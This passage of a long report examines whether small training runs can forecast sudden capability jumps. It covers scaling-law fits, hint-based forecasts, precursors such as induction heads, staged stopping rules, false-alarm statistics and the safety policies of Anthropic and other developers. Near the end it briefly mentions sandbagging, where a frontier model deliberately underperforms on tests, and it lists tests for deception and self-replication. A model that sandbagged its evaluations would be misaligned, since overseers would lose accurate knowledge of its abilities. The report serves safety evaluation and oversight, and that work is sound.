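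Another option is to fit accuracy directly to compute, leaving out the models that score at chance. This avoids the intermediate step, but it requires several models that can already do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a simple S-curve to Delphi's GSM8K scores. Its prediction for the largest model was 13 points too low using runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, and still 12 points too low using runs of up to 10^22. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, a curve through the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho as finding that scaling laws fitted directly to accuracy are often unreliable.

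Forecasts are much better for easy tests on which small models already do better than chance. TabPFN used the results of smaller models in the *DataDecide* collection to predict the average OLMES score of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters. *Meta Models* reports an average error of 1.6 percentage points, although the predictions were too low for the strongest models. The predictions extended only a short way beyond the smaller models' sizes, and TabPFN already had results at those sizes for every dataset in the test.

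### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose a different way to get information from models that fail a test. They give the models hints and measure how much help each model needs. In one version, the model sees the first part of a correct solution, without the final answer. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. The amount of help, H, runs from 0, which is the ordinary test with no hints, to 1.

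Accuracy rises smoothly with H, even in models that solve almost nothing without help. More help also has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fit one formula to both:

$$R(C,H) = \max\!\big(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here R is the accuracy, σ is the S-shaped function from the previous part, L and A are the lowest and highest values of the S-curve, and F is the minimum score, which even the weakest models get. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ gives the rate at which compute and help substitute for each other. If small models need steadily less help as they grow, the formula gives the size at which a model should need none. To predict the large model's score on the ordinary test, the researchers set H to 0.

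The smallest Delphi models, those trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, can't make much use of written hints. They solved at most 12% of the problems even after reading the entire solution up to the answer. For these models, van Adrichem and colleagues used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences each token. They gave the solution to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added its scores for the possible next tokens, weighted by H, to the small model's own scores. In this version, H can exceed 1.

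With these hints, a fit to models of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted the largest model's 25.9% to within 3 points. Over nine fits with different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. One fit used only the three smallest budgets, up to about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than twice Hillebrandt's figure. These results are the most encouraging so far for predicting an ability that small models lack.

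The method still has important limits. With a single run at each budget, its forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points, and the better forecasts needed three runs with different random seeds at all but the largest budgets. The forecasts spanned a 5,600-fold increase in compute, far short of the 50 million-fold increase to Grok 4's compute. The method also needs correct solutions to the problems and, in its best version, a stronger model that uses the same tokens. A developer trying to learn whether a new model will be the first to do something dangerous may have neither the solutions nor the stronger model.

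The kind of hint matters too. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested a procedure that simply gives the right answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model answer normally. Accuracy again rises smoothly with H, but all models that can't do the task unaided get the same scores, and the forecasts were very poor. A useful hint has to leave part of the problem for the model to solve, so that a better model can do more with it.

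### When smooth progress looks sudden

The term *emergent ability* usually refers to something that small models can't do at all and larger ones suddenly can. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps might come from how researchers score the models.

Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model's loss per token, ℓ, halves whenever compute grows a hundredfold. The probability of getting one token right is about e^(−ℓ), so the probability of getting all 20 right is about e^(−20ℓ).

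| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Expected score out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 10^21 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 10^23 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% | 9 |
| 10^25 | 0.10 | 90% | 14% | 68 |
| 10^27 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 184 |

The loss changes gradually, but a developer who counts complete answers sees no progress between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, then a few successes, then a useful ability. The small run would still score 0 out of 500 if the recipe were ten times as efficient, but its loss per token would show the difference immediately.

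A developer could also count rare successes by letting the model try each problem many times. At 10^21 FLOP in this example, about one attempt in 3,000 succeeds, so the test is slow but possible. At 10^19 FLOP, about one attempt in nine million succeeds.

Proxy metrics can also mislead when a problem has many solutions, because the probability of one particular solution is then a poor measure of ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven weak models on difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which they scored between 1.7% and 3.0%. Ranking the models by their loss on a correct solution was no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.05 with their true order. On AIME the correlation was 0.33, which is still weak. These models came from different families, so the proxy would probably work better within one recipe, but a smooth curve alone does not prove that a proxy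 measures the right thing.

When scores are near zero, even what makes one model better than another can be unclear. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the same models 50 attempts at each exam question and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The resulting ranking had almost nothing in common with the ranking by average accuracy. Success in any attempt can matter more for safety, since an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once.

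Some changes are sudden even on a gradual measure such as loss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined five versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at different points in training. It measured how much lower the models' loss was on the repeated part of random sequences that repeat. The difference was 0.022 after 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 at the next public checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because the measure is a difference in loss. The models had learned a new way of using earlier text.

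### Forecasting an ability from its precursor

The mechanism behind this change is the *induction head*, a part of the network that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Induction heads depend on a *previous-token head*, which gives each position information about the token before it. The previous-token head usually forms first, so Howe used it as an early warning.

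He trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for their random seeds. They learned to copy repeated text after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The time at which the precursor reached a set strength almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained this ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This warning typically came 975 steps in advance. A warning based on training loss ranked the models equally well but came only 50 steps in advance, when the change was already under way.

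Howe also tested for false alarms by training 15 models that could not learn the ability, because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. He then held the rule fixed and applied it to models with two new configurations. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of 20 runs.

To find the rule's weaknesses, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. The precursor formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so the rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which Howe had specified before the test, also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour. It gave no false alarms and ranked ten successful runs in the correct order.

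The timing also needed correcting, because halving the learning rate made the delay between the precursor and the ability 2.3 times as long. A fixed delay of 975 steps therefore no longer worked. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then tested a range based on it on five new runs, and the ability appeared within that range in all five.

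These are careful experiments, but Howe's paper is a single-author preprint about one simple ability in very small models. The forecasts also only predict when the ability will appear later in the same run, not whether a larger model will have an ability that a small one lacks. To apply the method to hacking, for example, a developer would first have to know which parts of the network make hacking possible and which of them form early. Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor.

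In Howe's experiments with small image classifiers, the forecasting rule that best avoided false alarms under normal training gave warnings 10,400 steps in advance, but the warnings disappeared when he changed the training procedure. A company would use Hillebrandt's test after changing its training procedure, so it would have to recheck any such alarm for each new procedure.

A finished small run would probably be long enough for induction heads themselves to form. All five Pythia versions, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, acquired the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, and the 290-million-parameter run trains on 5.8 billion. This comparison is rough because the timing depends on settings such as batch size. A very long run can also reverse the progress. The smallest Pythia model had partly lost its induction heads by 67 billion tokens.

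### Dangerous abilities in a 290-million-parameter model

A model trained with 10^19 FLOP lacks the dangerous abilities on Hillebrandt's list, such as hacking and deception, but some tests can still show relevant differences between training recipes.

| Test | Result to expect from the small model | Useful at this size? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on security code or specialist biology text | A precise number | Yes, to compare recipes |
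| Multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge | Accuracy near chance, but measurable probabilities for the right options | Yes, through the probabilities |
| Writing a short program that exploits a known flaw | Almost no successes, but a measurable loss on a known solution | Partly, perhaps with hints |
| Breaking into a simulated computer network | Failure | No |
| Deceiving an evaluator in pursuit of a goal | No meaningful result | No |
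| Copying itself to other computers and staying active | Failure | No |

The first three tests have known answers or typical texts, so the developer can measure the probability the model assigns to them. The earlier results on datasets suggest that such comparisons work reasonably well, at least for programming measured in bits per byte. A large improvement in predicting working attack code would justify a closer look at a recipe, even if the small model could not write such code.

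In the Delphi results, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K without help. When the researchers showed these models a solution with half the words hidden, all those trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%. A developer could try the same with short security problems, although a hint can make the test measure reading comprehension more than hacking skill.

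Small models cannot complete long tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of attacks on a simulated network, a model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which van Adrichem and colleagues estimate costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Delphi's models read at most 4,096 tokens at a time. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this on safety tests. A 290-million-parameter model might predict the last command of an attack, but that would be little evidence of whether a larger model could plan the attack, notice its mistakes and recover from them.

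Deception is even harder to predict from a small run, because there is no correct solution whose probability the developer could measure. A small model may well write lies because its training text contains many, but this does not mean it is pursuing a goal or tracking what an evaluator believes. Whether a large model deceives people also depends on its post-training, which the small model has not had. If a small model fails the tests for deception, network attacks and self-replication, the developer learns nothing about the recipe, because every recipe would give the same result at 10^19 FLOP.

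## Using the test to decide whether to stop

A small run can prevent a large one only if the developer knows in advance which result would stop it. That requires a signal reliable enough to act on, which is the last of the four premises. Predictions from 10^19 FLOP are too uncertain for a single result to justify cancelling a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A usable rule can start by using them to decide whether to look more closely before spending more.

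### Hillebrandt's rules

Hillebrandt proposed four rules for large runs. Developers should test more often as training goes on, for instance by shortening the intervals between tests exponentially after 10^22 FLOP. Software should search the results for breaks in the trend that are statistically significant at a level chosen beforehand. Training should stop automatically if the software finds such a break, or if early tests suggest the model will end up far beyond the frontier. Nobody should train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

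In a modern run, the frequent testing would begin almost at once, because 10^22 FLOP is only 0.1% of V4 Pro's pretraining. The rule also can't be followed literally, because exponentially shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. If the first interval is another 10^22 FLOP and each one is half as long as the last, the developer has to run infinitely many tests before reaching 3 × 10^22. A better version measures the intervals in orders of magnitude and spreads them over the whole run. Starting with an interval of 0.8 orders of magnitude and making each one 20% shorter than the last gives tests at 10^22, 6.3 × 10^22, 2.8 × 10^23, 9.0 × 10^23 and so on towards 10^26. This version would still need some minimum interval near the end.

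Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from full assessments every three months to every six. The changelog in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated comparisons with earlier models typically take days, while tests of specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks. A sensible schedule would therefore include automated tests at many checkpoints and the slower tests at a few planned points.

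Stopping automatically at every significant break would halt healthy runs. OLMo 3 32B's temporary collapse on one arithmetic test and the Pythia models' sudden ability to copy repeated text, both described earlier, were real breaks in a trend, but neither was a reason to abandon the model. A stopping rule therefore needs a minimum break size and a list of abilities in which a break would matter.

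### The cap at 10^26 FLOP

Hillebrandt chose a cap of 10^26 FLOP because, if scaling laws continued to hold, a model trained with that much compute might beat the best humans on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times as much, so at least one company has probably passed the cap.

A fixed cap also becomes looser as training recipes improve. If the compute needed for a given result has continued to halve every eight months, it fell about 27-fold between August 2023 and October 2026. The cap would now have to be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to be as strict as it was when Hillebrandt proposed it, and V4 Pro's pretraining alone used more than twice that much.

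Counting FLOP is also getting harder. Epoch AI notes that the usual method adds pretraining and post-training compute together as if both were equally productive. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, probably with less than 10% extra training compute. The usual method also omits the compute that goes into a *teacher*, a stronger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

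Teachers are a problem for the small run too. If a 290-million-parameter model learned from a frontier model, its recipe could look brilliant when most of its advantage came from the teacher. In a same-compute comparison, both recipes should use the same teacher, or neither should use one.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine. Epoch AI notes that developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared across companies. Crossing 10^26 FLOP would be a reasonable trigger for extra testing, but staying below it is not evidence that a model is safe.

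### Many tests, many false alarms

Searching for breaks across many benchmarks and checkpoints creates a multiple-testing problem. If each of m independent tests has a probability α of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

Suppose a developer checks 50 benchmarks at 20 checkpoints, which makes 1,000 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will give a false alarm. Even at 0.1%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 63%.

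The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 1,000 tests must use a significance level of 0.005%. A result must then be about 3.9 standard errors above expectations to trigger an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single test, so the developer will miss more real jumps. The correction is also stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring checkpoints and similar benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

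Hillebrandt suggested randomization instead. To apply it to small runs, a developer could train several models with each recipe, changing only the random seed, and record the new recipe's largest advantage on any benchmark. A program would then shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the models in every possible way and find the largest advantage each time. The original result is significant if it is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Each model's scores stay together during the shuffling, so the method accounts for correlations between benchmarks.

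Three seeds per recipe are barely enough. There are only 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the smallest possible error rate is 5%. With five seeds per recipe there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible rate is 0.4%. A company can afford ten small runs but not ten frontier runs, so it can't use this method on the large model. It can only compare that model's results with a forecast, and judge the difference by how wrong earlier forecasts were.

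Picking the best of many recipes causes a related error. Suppose a developer tries 100 new recipes that are all as good as the old one, so each has a true gain of 1, and each measured gain is typically off by a quarter. The highest measured gain will be about 1.75, just by luck. Retraining that recipe with new random seeds removes most of this exaggeration.

With these corrections, statistical significance still only helps to confirm that a gain is real, not that it is large enough to matter. With enough seeds, even a gain of 1.05 becomes significant. A safety rule therefore needs a threshold for the size of the gain.

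### A rule in stages

The evidence from the earlier sections suggests the following procedure.

1. Before training anything with the new recipe, the developer writes down the test texts, the baseline, the size of the planned run, the expected gain and the result that will count as an alarm.
2. The developer tunes the old and the new recipe equally thoroughly.
3. Both recipes get runs at 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, with five seeds at each size. If the large run will repeat some of its data, the small runs use a reduced dataset and repeat it as often.
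4. From these runs, the developer estimates the gain and how fast it changes with compute, and projects both to the planned run.
5. If the upper end of the projection crosses the threshold, a second team repeats the comparison with fresh seeds and a newly tuned baseline. The full run waits for its result.
6. Whether or not there was an alarm, the developer repeats the comparison at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP before starting the full run.

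The projection in step 4 needs the slope s of the gain on logarithmic axes:

$$s = \frac{\log f(C_2) - \log f(C_1)}{\log C_2 - \log C_1}, \qquad f(C) \approx f(C_1)\left(\frac{C}{C_1}\right)^{s}$$

The threshold should be in months, as in the earlier discussion of jumps. If the planned run uses C_new FLOP and the last frontier model used C_old, the new model will be ahead of the trend by about

$$d \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(f \cdot C_{\text{new}}/C_{\text{old}}\big)}{\ln 14} - \Delta t$$

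years, assuming that the old recipe is itself at the frontier. A threshold of six months would be a reasonable start. None of the five steps in the earlier table of record holders on Epoch AI's index was that large, so alarms should be rare. For a run with the same compute as the last frontier model and six months after it, the threshold corresponds to a 14-fold gain.

In this invented example, a recipe has a gain of 3 at 10^19 FLOP. The best estimate of its slope is 0.05, but the small runs are compatible with any slope from 0 to 0.15.

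| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if s = 0 | Gain if s = 0.05 | Gain if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10^21 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 10^23 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 10^25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 24 |

If the full run comes six months after the last frontier model and uses the same 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 6 puts it two months ahead of the trend and a gain of 24 puts it eight months ahead. The upper end of this range crosses the threshold, so the recipe triggers an alarm even though the best estimate is below it. The check at 10^21 FLOP begins to separate the possibilities, and the one at 10^23 should show whether the gain is large enough to cross the threshold.

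The whole procedure costs less than 0.1% of what Grok 4 is estimated to have cost. At the GPU prices used earlier, the 40 small runs cost $600 to $900, and a thorough search for good settings adds several thousand dollars per recipe. Three runs of each recipe at 10^21 FLOP cost $8,000 to $13,000. One run of the new recipe at 10^23 FLOP costs $130,000 to $210,000, and the developer can compare it with the loss curve of its earlier models instead of training a new baseline.

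The developer should be more careful with the 10^23 FLOP model than with the smaller ones, because with a gain of 12 it would be about as good as an old-recipe model trained with twice Chinchilla's compute. That means protecting it against theft, giving it some post-training and testing it directly for dangerous abilities. Marin's forecast worked across a 300-fold increase in compute. If the full run is much larger than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 300 times the size of the last check, another check at around 10^24 FLOP would be wise.

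Writing the plan down before the test prevents the developer from changing the criteria to suit the result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers register their methods in advance, but warns that people often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. The developer could allow corrections as long as someone records the reason and repeats the test with new seeds.

A result far below the forecast also deserves investigation, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends further testing when scores are unexpectedly low. The cause may well be a simple error in the test, but Hillebrandt noted that a break could also be a sign of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Sandbagging is implausible in a 290-million-parameter model but not in a frontier model.

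Someone must have the authority to stop training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams, and typically a designated person can halt training. Hillebrandt's automatic stop makes sense as a pause, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue later. Resuming should require a written decision from the designated person.

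### How to read an alarm

Large jumps are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the test is fairly good. In another invented example, 2 of 100 recipes would cause a large jump at full size. The test catches 70% of such recipes and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| No large jump | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| Total | 6.3 | 93.7 | 100 |

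On average there are 6.3 alarms, and only 1.4 of them, or 22%, are real. In general, if a share π of recipes carry a jump, the test catches a share p of those, and a share a of the rest set off false alarms, then

$$P(\text{jump} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)a}$$

A company that cancelled the full run after every alarm would give up 3.5 good recipes for each dangerous one, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. But if an alarm only leads to further checks, a false alarm costs about $10,000 and takes some days of work. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that developers may prefer to assess too many models, because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test.

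The first threshold can therefore be low. If a lower threshold catches 90% of the jumps but gives a false alarm for 20% of the other recipes, only 8% of the alarms are real. But following up all 21 alarms with six runs each at 10^21 FLOP costs just $170,000 to $270,000 or so.

How much the second check helps depends on what caused the first one's false alarms. In the original example, suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real jumps. If the false alarms are due to chance and only 5% of them recur, 84% of the confirmed alarms are real. If half of them recur because both checks use the same badly tuned baseline, only 34% are real. A second team should therefore tune the baseline again instead of only repeating the runs.

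A test that raises no alarm is much weaker evidence against a large jump than it seems. In the example, it lowers the probability of a large jump from 2% to 0.6%, assuming the test detects 70% of large jumps. That rate is too high if some jumps leave no trace in small runs, as with the switch to Chinchilla's scaling rule and the reinforcement learning behind o1. If half of all large jumps are like that, the test detects only 35%, and the probability of a large jump after no alarm is still 1.4%. A developer who skipped later tests because the small test raised no alarm could end up less safe than one who had never run it, so step 6 applies to every recipe.

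### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic once had rules that resembled Hillebrandt's. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, used "scaling" to mean better algorithms as well as more compute. In a text for the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, Anthropic said it tested for dangerous abilities at regular intervals as compute increased.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a full assessment of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, as measured on automated tests in risky fields. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered a full assessment. At 14-fold growth a year, effective compute grows fourfold in about six months, so the two triggers would normally come at about the same time. The first would come much sooner after a jump in capability.

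The same version required a pause in one situation, when an existing model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic had in place. Until it added that protection, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability. It would monitor new models during pretraining and pause any that matched the existing one. Suppose the existing model took 10^25 FLOP and a new recipe has a gain of 50. The new model would match it after only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and this rule would pause training there, but a rule based on FLOP would not. Tests understate an unfinished model's ability, so the pause would come late unless Anthropic tested copies that had completed learning-rate decay.

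Anthropic also required informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full assessment. It had earlier set a more ambitious requirement, a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of ability, which it removed in October 2024. Anthropic admits in its update log that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. If a leading developer could not confidently predict abilities over a sixfold increase, there is little reason to expect a single small run to predict them over a millionfold one.

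Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires neither a forecast before a training run nor tests at fixed steps of effective compute. Instead, Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, and additional analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

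One of Anthropic's thresholds does concern sudden progress. The company will consider AI research highly automated if, among other conditions, AI abilities advance at double the normal rate. In its example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by nine each year, so double the rate would multiply it by 81. But the acceleration must plausibly come from AI systems doing the research, so a jump caused by one clever human idea would not count.

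### What other companies and the law ask for

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework among them. Under such a framework, a company names dangerous abilities in advance and tests for them to help it make decisions about safeguards or further development.

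The Forum describes forecasting and testing during training as practices of some developers, not duties for all of them. Research and assessment teams often try to identify in advance which runs may bring a capability jump. One warning sign is a "compute multiplier", the industry term for a recipe with a large compute-equivalent gain. Some developers also track loss and benchmark scores during training, and a marked departure from the pattern of earlier models can lead to more tests and tighter security. This monitoring is close to Hillebrandt's idea, but it starts with the large run. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain number of FLOP from assessment, unless the models are specialised in a field such as biology. The Forum also says that extrapolating final abilities from early checkpoints is challenging.

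Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger pretraining runs are the main source of progress. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which models its stricter rules cover. V4 Pro's pretraining used 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, just below that threshold. If Magic's claims are right, its largest V5 model is better than V4 Pro with a sixth of the threshold compute. A better training recipe can therefore bring a model below the threshold while making it more capable. The exact count also depends on post-training and synthetic data, which Epoch AI says the Act includes.

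| Text | Forecast before training? | Tests during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | No, only informal forecasts between assessments | Yes, based on effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No | No fixed steps |
| Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Describes it as a practice of some developers | Describes it as a practice of some developers |
| EU compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | No | No, it only determines which models are covered |

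### Whether a company would obey the alarm

A training recipe that sets off the alarm is also the one that could bring the greatest commercial advantage, which makes it hard for a developer to promise a pause. Anthropic's recent changes to its commitments show this difficulty. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic still promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

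A large jump could create this kind of lead. But Anthropic would also need to know that its competitors had not found a similar recipe, and it cannot learn this from its own small runs.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow in practice. GovAI's point is a good reason to ask less of companies in a stopping rule. Few companies will promise to abandon their best recipe, but many could promise a few weeks of further tests before they scale it up.

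Such a delay costs least before the large run begins, because the company can use its chips for something else while it carries out the staged checks. Pausing a large run may leave the chips idle, and renting 100,000 H100 GPUs costs $32 million to $37 million a week at the prices given earlier.

Companies could also agree to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of this idea, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and pause if they show dangerous abilities. In another version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers. The paper calls the idea promising but warns that agreements between competitors could violate antitrust law. A legal duty would avoid part of this problem because companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

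### Secret baselines

A regulator cannot judge a reported gain without knowing the baseline, and a company that wants to avoid an alarm could choose as its baseline a recent internal recipe that is already much better than anything public. One possible solution is outside review like Anthropic's. Under version 3.4, reviewers see Risk Reports with almost no redactions and publish their assessment, but may not reveal details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a model passes the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

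A reviewer with similar access could inspect both recipes' loss curves and publish only the gain between them and the gain over a public recipe such as Delphi's. This would miss any gain the company never measured, so the reviewer should also be able to choose some of the test texts.

### The same test finds the best recipes

The last objection is that the staged rule could speed up AI progress. Careful tuning and repeating runs with different seeds help a developer find recipes worth scaling, whatever the reason for the test. The extra effect is probably small for leading companies, since Magic and Meta already fit scaling laws to small models before they commit to a larger run. Smaller developers would learn more from a published method. But the rule also gives both groups a reason to hold back at the top of the range, where they would otherwise see only a reason to speed up.

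It also gives researchers a reason to stay just below the threshold. A team could divide one large improvement into four changes with a gain of 3 each and test them separately. None would set off an alarm, although together they could have a gain of up to 81. Anthropic's old trigger avoided this by comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one, so that small steps added up. The staged rule should likewise use the recipe of the last fully assessed model as its baseline.
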